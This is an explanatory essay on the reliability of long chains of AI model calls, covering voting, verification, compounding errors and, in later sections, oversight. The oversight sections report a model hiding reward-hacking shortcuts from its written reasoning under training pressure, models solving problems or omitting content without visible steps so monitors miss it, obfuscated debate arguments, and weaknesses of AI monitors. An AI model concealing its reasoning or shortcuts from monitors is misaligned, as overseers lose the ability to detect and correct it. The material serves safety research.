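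The effect of voting follows from a comparison of mirror images. Take any sequence of votes in which the right answer wins. If it contains w wrong votes, it contains w + k right ones, so its probability is pʷ⁺ᵏ(1 − p)ʷ. Now turn every right vote into a wrong one and the reverse. In the new sequence the wrong answer wins, and the probability is pʷ(1 − p)ʷ⁺ᵏ. Whatever w is, the original sequence is (p ÷ (1 − p))ᵏ times as likely as its mirror image. The right answer is therefore that many times as likely to win overall, and since one of the two must win, its chance is

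1 ÷ (1 + ((1 − p) ÷ p)ᵏ).

When p is 0.99, (1 − p) ÷ p is 1/99, so each additional vote of lead makes a wrong step about 99 times less likely.

| Required lead k | Chance that a step goes wrong | Chance that a million steps all go right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | about 10⁻⁴³⁶⁵ |
| 2 | 1 in 9,802 | about 10⁻⁴⁴ |
| 3 | 1 in 970,300 | 36% |
| 4 | 1 in 96 million | 99% |

Raising the required lead from three votes to four increases the average number of votes per step from 3.1 to 4.1, so a third more computing raises the program's chance of success from 36% to 99%. But the number of votes needed rises steeply as p approaches one half. At p = 0.6, a 99% chance of completing a million steps requires a lead of 46 and about 230 votes per step.

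If p is below one half and all the wrong votes agree, voting lowers accuracy. At p = 0.4, a single call is right 40% of the time, but requiring a lead of three votes reduces this to 23%, and a lead of ten reduces it to under 2%. If the wrong votes are scattered over several answers, a right answer with 40% of the votes can still win, so the exact requirement is that no wrong answer is more common than the right one.

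### A million moves without a mistake

Meyerson and colleagues tested this on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of disks. The player has to move the stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With D disks, this takes 2ᴰ − 1 moves. In tests earlier in 2025, leading models that wrote out the whole solution succeeded reliably with up to five or six disks but failed almost completely with more.

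In November 2025, MAKER solved the puzzle with 20 disks, making all 1,048,575 moves without an error. Each vote on a move was a separate call to gpt-4.1-mini, a small model without extended reasoning. The prompt contained the rules, the last move, the current position and a strategy: if the last move did not involve the smallest disk, move the smallest disk one peg clockwise; otherwise, make the only legal move that does not involve it. Each call returned a move and the resulting position. The first answer to lead by three votes won, and ordinary code passed it to the next step.

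The researchers had chosen the model and the lead by testing random steps. A lead of three is enough for a 95% chance of a perfect run only if single calls are right at least 99.64% of the time. The model did better than this, with an error rate of about one in a thousand for answers of ordinary length, and the rate did not rise as the number of disks grew.

MAKER also discarded answers that exceeded 750 tokens or had the wrong format, and asked again. Roughly 10% of answers longer than about 700 tokens were wrong, often because the model had misread the position and then reasoned in circles. Such answers were rare, so discarding them hardly changed the average error rate, but it mattered more for steps on which several calls made mistakes. If errors were independent, the first two votes should both have been wrong on only one or two of the million steps. This happened much more often when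 the researchers kept long answers and repaired faulty formats.

Discarding an answer is useful because a gap is easier to handle than a false answer. *On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (2026) analyses networks of agents with methods from coding theory, the study of reliable communication over faulty channels. Its model covers only pieces that are known to be missing, so it does not apply to debate between models, whose messages can be persuasive and wrong.

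Step 10,241 needed 18 votes. The prompt listed the disks on each peg from bottom to top, so disk 2, at the end of the third peg's list, was on top. Some calls took disk 14, at the start of that list, to be the top disk and moved disk 13 onto that peg. The right answer eventually won, and its lead kept growing in extra samples drawn afterwards. But the case shows that separate calls can make the same mistake for no apparent reason, on a step no harder than its neighbours.

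When each call makes one move, the expected cost grows in proportion to

s × ln s.

The logarithm appears because the required lead grows slowly as the task gets longer. At p = 0.99, a 95% chance of success requires a lead of four votes for a million steps and six for a billion, so a task a thousand times as long costs about 1,500 times as much. Voting is much less efficient if each call makes m moves instead of one, because a vote is right only if all m moves are right. For the same lead, this multiplies the cost by about 1 ÷ pᵐ⁻¹, or about 23,000 for calls of 1,000 moves at p = 0.99. The calculation favours very short calls because it leaves out the cost of reading the prompt on each call.

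MAKER followed a given strategy, using steps the researchers had defined in advance. A few lines of ordinary code can solve the same puzzle. The result is therefore strong evidence that a call tree can reliably carry out a known method, but little evidence about whether it can find one. Meyerson and colleagues call finding a method "insight" and carrying it out "execution". They expect insight to be harder to vote on because two good ideas rarely match word for word.

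They tried a small version in which the calls also chose how to divide the task. Some calls proposed ways to split a multiplication problem, others voted on the proposals, and further calls solved the parts and combined the results, again with votes. With enough votes, the system solved every problem with two five-digit numbers and 95% of those with two six-digit numbers. Multiplication is a favourable case because there are many textbook methods for dividing it.

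### When calls make the same mistake

The voting formula assumes that each call is an independent attempt, but copies of one model share their training, and here they also share a prompt. As a result, many agents can reach the same wrong answer by similar reasoning, which *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) calls "confabulation consensus".

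*Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models* (2026) gives a simple model of nine workers who decide by majority vote, where a shared failure makes every worker likely to err on some questions. Suppose each worker is wrong on 10% of ordinary questions, but the shared failure raises this to 80% on one question in 20. A single worker is then wrong 13.5% of the time. If these errors were independent, a majority of nine would be wrong 0.35% of the time. With the shared failure, it is wrong 5% of the time, and adding workers doesn't help because the majority will almost always be wrong on the questions the failure affects.

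*State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) proves that a limit of this kind exists even when there are no clearly separate bad cases. In its model, each agent's judgment depends partly on random influences that all agents share and partly on its own. If e is the error rate of one agent and ρ the share of the variation that is common to all, the error rate of an infinitely large majority is

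Φ(Φ⁻¹(e) ÷ √ρ),

where Φ(x) is the chance that a standard normal variable is below x. An agent that errs 10% of the time, with half of the variation shared, gives an error rate of 3.5% however many agents vote. Over 100 steps, the chance of no error would be under 3% if the steps failed independently of one another.

The way a tree combines votes also matters. Suppose nine workers report to three leads, and each lead passes up only the majority view of its three workers. If five of the nine are right but are split 3, 1 and 1 among the leads, two of the three leads report the wrong answer. The tree can avoid this error if each lead passes up the vote count, which takes only slightly more text.

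### A few hard steps

MAKER's errors were spread mostly evenly over the moves. *LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026) examined Checkers Jumping, a puzzle in which errors are spread unevenly. It has a row of 2n + 1 cells, with n red pieces on the left, n blue pieces on the right and one empty cell between them. A piece can slide forward into the empty cell or jump over one piece of the other colour to reach it. The aim is to swap the two sides, which takes (n + 1)² − 1 moves. As in MAKER, each prompt contained a complete strategy and the current position, and the models could not use other tools.

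With 11 pieces a side and one call per move, OpenAI's o4-mini solved the puzzle in 14% of runs. Over 143 moves, this corresponds to an average accuracy of 98.6% per move. Voting with a lead of three raised the success rate to 76%, but would have raised it above 99.9% if the errors had been spread evenly.

The errors were concentrated on a few moves. With 12 or more pieces a side, o4-mini got some moves wrong more than half the time but almost never failed on most others. It usually chose the right move but wrote out the new position incorrectly, typically leaving out one red piece when another joined a long row of them. GPT-5.2 tended to add a blue piece instead. Voting makes such mistakes more likely, and a worker that sees only the latest position can't know that a piece is missing.

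Pushkin and Abbé's method, also called LEAD, looks several moves ahead when the votes disagree. The program collects as many separate predictions of the next move as there are pieces on a side, and accepts the move if all agree. If they don't, it collects sequences of eight moves, some starting from the current position and some from the one before. It discards any sequence that contradicts the move already made, then counts the remaining sequences' predictions for the current move as votes until one answer leads by three. The table gives the success rates of o4-mini over 50 runs.

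| Pieces a side | Moves | Voting on single moves | LEAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 143 | 76% | 100% |
| 12 | 168 | 16% | 56% |
| 13 | 195 | 0% | 76% |

LEAD did better on the longest puzzle than on the one before it, which is further evidence that success depends less on the number of moves than on whether any of them is too hard for the model.

Starting earlier helps because a move can be hard at the beginning of an answer and easy in the middle of one. With 15 pieces a side, GPT-5.2 got its hardest move right half the time when it started there, 74% of the time when it started one move earlier, and every time when it started two or three moves earlier. Combining different starting points was the most important part of the method. Without it, o4-mini's success rate with 13 pieces fell from 76% to 0%. When the program combined them but did not look ahead, the rate was 28%.

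With 13 pieces a side, the method used about 7 million tokens per solution, compared with 1.5 million for voting on single moves. It also relies on disagreement between votes to detect hard moves. If a model makes the same mistake 95% of the time, all 17 votes will agree on it in 42% of cases, and the program will accept it without looking ahead. False agreement became so common for GPT-5.2 and a Qwen model on the largest puzzles that Pushkin and Abbé raised the number of first votes to 70.

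There may be simpler remedies. The hard moves differed from model to model, so a vote among different models might avoid some of the errors. Pushkin and Abbé also suggest numbering the pieces, so that one is harder to lose in a long row. And since most of the errors came from copying the position, ordinary code could have updated the position from the chosen move. That would be the obvious solution in a practical pipeline, but someone first has to find out which step keeps failing and why.

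### Keeping results that pass a check

If a program can check each step, it can keep the results that pass and repeat only the steps that fail, without any voting. Suppose a task has 100 steps, each call is right 90% of the time, and the check is perfect. Restarting the whole task until one run is entirely right would take about 37,600 runs on average, while retrying only the failed steps would take about 111 calls in total.

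Real checks sometimes accept wrong results, and the next steps then build on them. In *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (October 2026) analysed a program that keeps the first result to pass, retries after a rejection, and gives up after a fixed number of rejections. They show that allowing more retries does not make the accepted results more accurate. For example, suppose 45% of the answers to a step are right and pass, 5% are wrong and pass, and the check rejects the other half. One in ten accepted answers is then wrong, however many attempts the program allows. More retries only make the program less likely to give up. With voting, by contrast, extra calls do improve the chosen answer as long as the right one is the most common.

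The longer the chain, the fewer wrong acceptances it can tolerate. For a guaranteed chance of at least 1 − δ that all N steps are right, the share α of accepted results that are wrong must satisfy

α < 1 − (1 − δ)^(1/N).

To keep a 100-step chain's risk of failure to 5%, at most about one accepted result in 1,950 can be wrong. For 1,000 steps, the limit is about one in 19,500. These limits assume the worst case, in which later steps never repair a mistake, so a system that can repair some mistakes may work with a less accurate check.

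When the check is accurate enough, the task needs only a modest number of attempts. In an example by Liu and colleagues, a task has 100 steps, the check rejects half of all attempts, and two in 10,000 accepted results are wrong. If each step is allowed up to 12 attempts, the whole task succeeds more than 95% of the time and takes fewer than 200 attempts on average. But a stricter check usually costs more to run and rejects more good results. If the program requires every result to pass several imperfect checks, it may accept almost nothing on a long chain. Under some further conditions, accepting results that pass most of the checks avoids this.

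A correct answer can also be unsafe to reuse. It may leave out an assumption that a later step needs, and the reasoning the program stores with it may be wrong even if the answer has been checked. Players in Ought's relay had a looser version of this problem with their notes.

Liu and colleagues' experiments do not test these guarantees. In one, including the answer to a first mathematics problem in the prompt raised success on a second from 36% to 57%, but the problems were unrelated and the instructions also differed, so the gain may have little to do with reuse. Their arithmetic tests show more about what a good check could achieve. A small DeepSeek model solved 8% of three-digit additions in base 7 on its first attempt, but found the right answer to 98% of them within 32 attempts. A perfect check could pick out those answers even though they were far from a majority of the attempts. On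 multiplications in base 7 with seven or more digits, 32 attempts produced no right answer, so neither checking nor voting would have helped.

### Models misled by their own mistakes

The product law also assumes that p stays the same throughout the task. Sinha and colleagues tested this with a deliberately simple task. The prompt contained a dictionary that paired English words with whole numbers between −99 and 99. In each turn the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. Nearly all the models got the first turn right almost every time. But Qwen3-32B, the best of the models that answered without reasoning first, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs.

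To find out why, the researchers edited the record of a model's earlier answers to contain a chosen share of wrong ones. The more errors the record contained, the more new ones the model made at turn 100. Larger models handled long records better, but their own past errors still made them less accurate. The researchers suggest that a model trained to continue text plausibly will continue error-filled text with more errors.

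The effect disappeared in Qwen3 models that reason before answering, even when every earlier answer was wrong. It also weakened when the researchers removed the record from the prompts of other models. A call tree is similarly designed so that a worker doesn't see how often earlier workers went wrong. The worker still receives their results, so a wrong total remains wrong even if the next addition is correct.

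Shortening the record can also hurt performance. Mittal (2026), in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, tested nine models, all small or old, on tasks such as keeping accounts and applying a series of edits to a short text. As the number of steps grew, success fell faster when the models saw only a carried-over state and the most recent turns than when they saw the full record. In the Towers of Hanoi, by contrast, a worker needs only the current position and the last move. Whether a short prompt helps seems to depend on whether it leaves out anything relevant.

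Mittal also compared the product law with a straight decline and a sudden drop, and the law fitted best in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task. But accuracy on single steps fell from 58% in the first third of a long run to 44% in the last, and models rarely recovered from a mistake. In a task that required following a hidden chain of links, Qwen2.5-72B succeeded 87% of the time with 8 links. The law predicts 0.87² ≈ 76% for 16 links, but the model succeeded 13% of the time. The paper's projections for longer tasks are unreliable, because its formula gives 2% for eight steps at its average step accuracy of 0.61, not the 42% it reports.

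### Failure rates and the length of a task

Most real tasks have no agreed number of steps, so researchers often measure their length by the time a person needs. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute of human working time. This is the product law with minutes in place of steps. An agent then has a half-life, the task length at which it succeeds half the time, and doubling the length squares the chance of success. Ord found that this model fitted the measurements in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), by the research organisation METR, about as well as METR's own curve, which has an extra parameter. He took the fit as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many parts that must all succeed, and that the agents of the time were bad at recovering from mistakes.

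In February 2026, Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, gave up the constant rate. Gus Hamilton had fitted METR's data with the more flexible formula

chance of success = exp(−(t ÷ λ)^κ),

where t is the length of the task, λ sets the scale, and κ = 1 gives a constant failure rate. For every AI model, κ came out below 1, typically around 0.6, while for people it was about 0.37. If an agent succeeds half the time on tasks of a certain length, a constant rate predicts 25% on tasks twice as long, whereas κ = 0.6 predicts 35% and the human value 41%.

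The two assumptions give much more divergent predictions for short tasks that have to be reliable. Take an agent that succeeds half the time on ten-hour tasks. With a constant failure rate, it would succeed 99% of the time on tasks of almost nine minutes, but with κ = 0.6 only on tasks of about half a minute. METR's curve fits the data slightly better than Hamilton's and predicts tasks about 20 times as long at 99% reliability. Ord concludes that nobody knows how long tasks can be if an agent must complete them 99% of the time, the reliability that many steps in a call tree would need.

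A falling curve of this kind can appear even if an agent does not become more reliable as it works. Suppose half of all tasks carry a constant 1% risk of failure per minute and the other half a constant 10%. The average success rate is 63% for ten-minute tasks, 47% for 20 minutes and 34% for 40 minutes. A single constant failure rate that fits the ten-minute figure would predict 39% for 20 minutes and 15% for 40. The failure rate seems to decline with length only because nearly all the successes among the longer tasks come from the easy half.

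Ord mentioned this possibility in 2025, and Zhao (2026) proves in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that, under a standard statistical model, a curve with κ = 0.6 is compatible with a failure rate that falls, stays constant or rises during each task. Running the same tasks repeatedly can narrow these possibilities by showing how much the tasks differ in difficulty. But that inference assumes the opening steps of a long task are as easy as they would be in a short one.

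Zhao tested this assumption on chains of simple calculations, where each step multiplies the last result by one given number and adds another. The long version of each problem began with the same 24 steps as the short version. Qwen3-8B got these 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when they were the whole task, and in 573 of 800 when another 24 followed. In a similar test of 48 and 96 steps, gpt-oss-20b's success rate on the shared steps fell by 31.5 percentage points. For both models, the largest part of the drop seemed to come from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt.

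This is a good argument for separate calls, because p for a step evidently depends on what surrounds the step. It also means a developer can't measure p on short tasks and use the product law to predict how one long call will perform. The prediction is safer for a call tree in which every worker gets the same kind of short prompt, as in MAKER.

### What makes correction work

Voting and retrying can keep errors from compounding under the product law if the steps are checkable, the errors are independent, p is above one half, and the program can recover from a mistake, though a system does not always need all four. With a perfect check, p can be as low as the 8% seen in the addition problems, as long as the right answer eventually turns up. Without any check, voting can still work if the calls err independently and are usually right. Looking ahead, as LEAD does, can catch a mistake before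 the program commits to it.

The quality of the checks depends mostly on the task. According to *DIANOIA* (2026), some programming tasks allow complete verification, mathematical word problems offer only partial evidence, and many open questions have no outside check. Albayaydh and colleagues report that stronger reasoning models raised the success rate on the travel plans from 0.6% to about 10%, and that adding formal verifiers and critics raised it to about 65%.

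Using reviewers in place of a missing check brings back the problem of shared errors. In *DIANOIA*'s model, four reviewers who each err 10% of the time would all be wrong in 0.01% of cases if their errors were independent, but in 3% of cases if their errors had a correlation of 0.3.

Nobody can measure p for the many steps in alignment research and long-range policy that have no outside check, because measuring it requires known correct answers. Copies of one model will also tend to make the same misjudgment, so a large majority for one answer would mainly reflect the copies' similarity.

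## Whether reading the steps tells an overseer what the whole is doing

A person can read steps that no program can check. The case for judging AI systems by their steps depends on such reading, and it assumes that someone who has read the steps knows what the system is doing. This assumption fails if the text leaves out the real reasons for an answer. It can also fail when the text leaves nothing out, because every step may look sound in an argument that is wrong as a whole.

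### Written steps and real reasons

A model's written reasoning is faithful if the steps it contains are the reasons for the model's answer. It is unfaithful if the model would have given the same answer whatever steps it had written, or if the steps leave out something that influenced the answer. For example, if a user remarks that the answer is probably B, a model may choose B because of the remark and then write an argument for B that never mentions it.

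*Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) tested whether splitting a question makes a model's reasoning more faithful. The researchers, nearly all at Anthropic, used a model with the same base as Claude 1.3 and 1,200 multiple-choice questions from four collections. One question was whether the cartoon dog Scooby-Doo could fit in a kangaroo's pouch.

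They compared three ways of reasoning. In chain of thought, the model reasons step by step in one text and then answers. In decomposition within one context, the model also writes a single text, but as a series of sub-questions and answers. The sub-questions ask, for example, what kind of animal Scooby-Doo is, how big a Great Dane is, and how big a pouch is. In decomposition across separate contexts, one call writes the sub-questions and a fresh call answers each of them without seeing the original question. If a sub-question depends on an earlier answer, the model first writes that answer into it. A final call gets the original question with all the sub-questions and their answers, and chooses an option.

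Isolation should help because a call can't adjust its answer to fit something it hasn't been shown. The call that estimates the size of a pouch isn't told that the question is about Scooby-Doo, or that the user expects him to fit. The last call also depends more on the written answers, since it has no access to any other reasoning from earlier calls. But the calls that write the sub-questions and choose the option do see the user's remark, so isolation protects only the calls in between from its influence.

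Nobody can look up a model's real reasons, so the researchers changed the text and watched whether the answer changed. They cut the reasoning off after each step and had the model answer from what was left. They also had the model put a mistake into one step, continue from there and answer again. If the answer stays the same after either change, the model probably did not need the reasoning. Finally, they added a remark in which the user suggested a wrong option, and measured how far accuracy fell. They never saw the model mention the remark in its reasoning, so a fall in accuracy shows that the remark influenced the answer without appearing in the reasoning.

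| | Chain of thought | Decomposition, one context | Decomposition, separate contexts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 86.0% | 85.6% | 81.8% |
| Answers that changed when the reasoning was cut short, averaged over the cuts | 10.8% | 11.7% | 20.5% |
| Answers that changed after a planted mistake | 9.6% | 28.7% | 33.6% |
| Accuracy lost when the user suggested a wrong option | 21.3 points | 29.1 points | 9.2 points |

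Separate contexts were the most faithful on all three measures, but they were 4.2 points less accurate than chain of thought. With worked examples and no reasoning, the model scored 79.7%, so separate contexts kept only a third of chain of thought's gain over that baseline. Some of the loss came from sub-questions that made no sense without the original question. The model sometimes repeated such a sub-question unchanged and again got no answer.

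The user's suggestion hurt single-context decomposition most, which lost more than a model that answered without reasoning (16.6 points). The question-and-answer format therefore gave no protection against the suggestion, but separating the calls probably did. In another test, the correct option in every worked example was A, which hardly affected any of the three methods and so did not show a difference between them.

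These measures show that the text affected the answer, but not that it contains all the reasons for it. Sensitivity to planted mistakes also means that a worker will pass on a wrong sub-answer, because it relies on what it reads. The extra faithfulness of a call tree comes partly from this reliance. The experiment used one model, now obsolete, and questions it could mostly answer without help.

### What training does to the text

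Developers now train models to reason at length before they answer, and this training can change what they write down. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, separate from any released model, in which a penalty for shortcuts also applied to the written reasoning. A shortcut here is a way of getting a high score that the developers did not intend, such as a program that passes the tests without doing its job. According to the results quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions rose by 26% over the run, while words associated with shortcuts became 61% rarer in its reasoning. The share of shortcuts that the reasoning did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

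If the number of shortcuts increased by 26%, there were 126 at the end for every 100 at the start. The model would have mentioned 89 of the original 100 but only 80 of the later 126, so the number it left out would have risen from 11 to 46. An overseer who counted mentions would have concluded that the problem was getting slightly better.

In a comparable run without visible reasoning, the penalty had no text to act on, and mentions of shortcuts stayed about constant. The penalty on the text therefore seems to have made the mentions disappear. This is one small run and one comparison, so the percentages may not carry over to other models. The drop in mentions is still what one would expect, because leaving out a word is an easier way to avoid the penalty than solving the task honestly.

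Early supporters of process supervision did not always distinguish steps that are part of the work from steps that report how the model did it. Grading a step that is part of the work, such as the product 300 × 5,019, improves the work, but grading a report rewards whatever graders like to read, regardless of what the model did. A developer who trains the workers in a call tree can avoid some of this by grading only the answer each call returns, not the reasoning inside the call. But a good answer also has to state how far the worker above can rely on it. That statement is also a report, and a grader who can't check it may reward confidence.

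Some models can also control their written reasoning surprisingly well. According to Cheng, Gemini 3.1 Pro scores higher than any current model on a test of this ability, but nobody knew this when Google released the model because the test did not exist yet.

Models also depend less on writing out their steps than they used to. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), at the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that let an overseer catch a misbehaving agent are weakening, some faster than they had expected. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), reports that in the institute's tests OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student an estimated 40 minutes, without writing down any steps. Earlier models had managed at most about six minutes'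 worth. Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, although they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. The tests do not show how often models leave content out without being told.

A change in design may be part of the reason. In September 2026, Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026) relayed a press report that Astra would use "recurrent depth", which lets it work outside the usual sequence of reasoning steps.

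For a call tree, the 40 minutes matter more than the technique. Ought wanted to keep the unreadable parts of a system small, and assumed that narrow questions and short answers would do this. Christiano's proposal gave each worker about ten minutes. A single call to Astra can now do several times as much thinking as that, at least in mathematics, and return one line. The messages between calls are still readable, but more unreadable thinking can happen between them.

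### A flaw that nobody can locate

Even if every message is faithful, an overseer can read a whole argument, find each step plausible and still accept a false conclusion.

Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update*, encountered this problem in 2020 while testing debate on physics questions. Two people argued for different answers before a judge who knew less physics than they did. The researchers found rules against most of the dishonest debater's tricks. For instance, if a debater made only true statements but drew a misleading conclusion from them, the opponent could move the debate to whether the statements supported the answer. They found no rule against what they called obfuscated arguments, in which both debaters know that the conclusion is wrong but neither can tell which step is wrong.

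For example, a dishonest debater could claim that 8,633 is prime and divide the claim into nine sub-claims: that no number from 2 to 10 divides it, that no number from 11 to 20 does, and so on up to 92. The ranges can stop there because 93 × 93 is more than 8,633. The first eight sub-claims are true, but the last is false because 8,633 = 89 × 97. A standard quick test can show that a number is not prime without finding a factor. For a number this small, anyone can also find the false sub-claim by trying all the divisors. But for a suitable 617-digit number, no publicly known method would find a factor in a reasonable time. The quick test would still work, so the honest debater would know that one of the sub-claims was false but not which one.

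Barnes and Christiano doubt that this particular trick would fool a judge, because the honest side can explain that finding factors is much harder than testing for them. They give a more general recipe in logic. Let F be the false conclusion, and let A, B and C be statements that seem as likely to be true as false. "X → Y" means "if X, then Y", and is false only if X is true and Y is false. The dishonest debater makes four claims:

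1. B → A
2. (B → A) → A
3. C → (A → F)
4. (C → (A → F)) → (A → F)

Claims 1 and 2 together imply A. Claims 3 and 4 imply A → F, so F follows. The logic is valid, so at least one claim must be false, and in fact exactly one is.

| A | The other statement that matters | False claim |
|---|---|---|
| false | B is true | 1 |
| false | B is false | 2 |
| true | C is true | 3 |
| true | C is false | 4 |

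As far as an honest opponent who doesn't know A, B or C can tell, each claim is therefore 75% likely to be true. The dishonest debater can split every claim again in the same way, which doubles the number of claims and still leaves exactly one of them false. It took two rounds to reach four claims, and after ten rounds there are 1,024, each 99.9% likely to be true.

Barnes and Christiano describe a version that uses everyday arguments instead of formulas. The debater picks a sub-claim that is probably true if the answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if the answer is wrong, argues that the sub-claim supports the answer, and repeats this many times. They thought a debater could build such an argument for every physics question they had studied.

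Honest arguments can look much the same. Researchers had worked out less than half of one honest argument, and it already had about 30 claims. The judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a single claim to favour the honest side. A dishonest opponent could say that this argument, too, must contain a mistake somewhere. An expert who has solved hundreds of physics problems can also be rightly confident of an answer without being able to justify it in steps a layperson could check.

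In a tree of model calls, the same thing can happen without a dishonest debater if a worker splits its question into parts that the model cannot answer reliably. The discussion under the post makes this point about amplification, and adds that one can't always tell such a tree from a good one without unpacking all of it. Barnes and Christiano concluded that a large argument deserves trust either when it is small enough for random checking to find a single flaw, or when it is robust enough that only many flaws together would make it wrong.

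### The prover and the estimator

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes a form of debate that spares the honest debater the impossible task of finding the flaw. One model, the prover, gives an answer and splits it into sub-claims. The other, the estimator, only has to state how likely the sub-claims are to be true, separately and in combination. The prover then picks one sub-claim and says whether the estimator's probability for it is too low or too high. The debate continues with that sub-claim, which the prover splits again, until the remaining claim is simple enough for a person to judge.

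The prover's statement works like a bet. If the estimator gives a claim the probability p and the prover calls this too low, the prover scores 1 − p if the claim is true and −p if it is false. If the prover calls p too high, the signs are reversed. A human judges only the last claim. In earlier rounds, the estimator's probabilities for the new sub-claims replace the human verdict, so an estimator that contradicts itself loses points. The stakes rise with each round so that a string of small losses doesn't outweigh the round that exposes the estimator's error.

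Take the four claims above, with one of them false and nobody able to say which. The estimator gives each of them 75% and adds that exactly one is false. A prover who picks one at random and calls 75% too low has an average score of

¾ × (1 − ¾) + ¼ × (0 − ¾) = 0.

The prover has gained nothing from the obfuscated argument. If all four claims had been true, an honest prover would have won a quarter of a point every time, so the estimator can't just doubt everything.

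Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove a theorem with two parts. Let d be the number of levels of splitting and ρ a number that measures how sensitive the argument is to small errors. The first part concerns an honest prover who can answer every sub-question and has a split with sensitivity ρ. On nearly all questions, this prover scores on average at least 1 ÷ ρᵈ⁺¹ against any estimator. The second part applies to any prover, honest or not. For each one there is an estimator, with only moderately more computing power, that keeps the prover's average score to at most

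(share of questions the prover answers correctly) ÷ ρᵈ⁺¹ + η,

where η is a small margin that shrinks as the estimator gets more computing power. A prover that is right 70% of the time can thus earn little more than 70% of what an honest one is sure of. Training the prover to score well then favours correct answers, even on questions that the person at the end could never judge directly.

The first part requires the argument to be stable, meaning that if each sub-claim's truth value changes with probability at most ε, the conclusion changes with probability at most ρ × ε. The paper's example is the claim that most studies of a drug show it works. If two thirds of them do, a critic has to overturn a quarter of the favourable studies to remove the majority, so ρ = 4 regardless of the number of studies.

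Whether the method is practical depends largely on ρ, because the number of debates needed before training gets a useful signal grows like ρᵈ. Suppose each claim rests on three sub-claims and there are seven levels, which gives 3⁷ = 2,187 claims at the bottom. If a conclusion needs all three of its sub-claims, ρ is 3 and the signal takes on the order of 2,187 debates, which is no better than checking the bottom claims at random. If any two of the three are enough and all three are true, ρ is 1.5 and the signal takes on the order of 1.5⁷, or about 17, debates. The method therefore works better for arguments that have more evidence than they need. It helps little with long arguments in which every step must be right, where a flaw is easiest to hide.

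When every split the prover can find is unstable, the protocol rejects the answer even if it is true. Instability doesn't help a false argument pass, so the stability assumption limits the method's usefulness more than its safety. For mathematics, where one wrong line can ruin a proof, Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest having a computer check the proof in Lean and reserving debate for less exact claims.

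Several gaps remain between the theorem and a working system. The proof shows that a good estimator exists, but the procedure that constructs it uses the true answers, which nobody has in practice. The bound on the estimator's size grows about eightfold with each sub-claim added to a split, so the splits have to be small. The person at the end has to judge correctly, but people make systematic mistakes. The paper contains no experiments. The July 2026 revision corrects an error in the definition of stability in the first version of the main theorem.

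The guarantee also concerns average scores over many questions. It gives developers a reason to expect honest answers from a model they have trained this way, but an overseer can't use it to tell whether a single finished argument is sound.

### Reading a tree of thousands of calls

In such a debate, a person judges one claim at the end of one path. Reading a whole tree takes far longer. The table uses the tree from the creatine example, with five sub-questions at every split, and assumes that a person can read each call in one minute, which is optimistic if a call contains a page of evidence.

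| Levels of splitting | Calls | Reading time |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 187 | 3 hours |
| 4 | 937 | 16 hours |
| 5 | 4,687 | 78 hours |
| 6 | 23,437 | 391 hours, or about ten working weeks |

OpenAI's agents exchanged 2.7 million messages while they worked on the Navier–Stokes problem. Reading them at one minute each would take 45,000 hours, or more than 22 working years, not counting what the agents wrote for themselves.

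The obvious alternative is to read a random sample. If a share s of the calls is flawed, the chance that a sample of n calls contains at least one flawed call is about

1 − (1 − s)ⁿ.

If 1% of the calls are flawed, an overseer who reads 299 at random has a 95% chance of seeing at least one flawed call. That takes five hours, and the number of calls needed hardly depends on the size of the tree. But if only one of the 4,687 calls in a five-level tree is flawed, a sample of 299 has a 6% chance of including it, and the overseer would have to read 4,453 calls for a 95% chance. Sampling therefore suits results that tolerate some errors, such as a percentage score for the accuracy of a text. It is nearly useless for the 1,024 claims in the logic example, where even someone who read every claim could not tell which one was false.

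Sampling also works poorly when the harm comes from a combination of steps. If two calls are harmless separately but dangerous together, a sample of 299 from 4,687 contains both about once in 250 attempts, and the reader would still have to notice the connection. The calculation also assumes that readers recognise every flaw they see. If they miss half, they need to read 598 calls instead of 299. In Ought's experiment with film reviews, people often misjudged single steps because the clues were elsewhere in the text. An overseer who reads only the top of the tree to save time may be reading messages that got there because they were persuasive.

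So developers have models do the reading. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that one leading model now typically monitors another by reviewing its actions and written reasoning. Suppose five of the 4,687 calls are harmful, and a monitor flags 90% of harmful calls and 1% of harmless ones. A person would then read about 51 flagged calls instead of all 4,687, which takes less than an hour, and the monitor would miss an average of 0.5 harmful calls.

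These figures assume that the monitor's mistakes are unrelated to the workers' mistakes. If the monitor were a copy of the workers' model, it might miss all five harmful calls, and the person would then spend the hour on 47 false alarms and conclude the tree was safe. A monitor that reads written reasoning also depends on that reasoning being faithful, and text that persuades the next worker may also persuade the monitor. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) says that many monitoring techniques are new and that their limits are poorly understood.

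Developers can test a monitor by planting faults in a tree and counting how many it flags. Only this method can produce a figure like 90%, because nobody knows how many real faults a tree contains. But people can plant only faults that they know how to construct and recognise, so even if the monitor catches 90% of those, developers still don't know how often it catches faults that no person would have noticed.

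## Whether dividing the work beats one strong model

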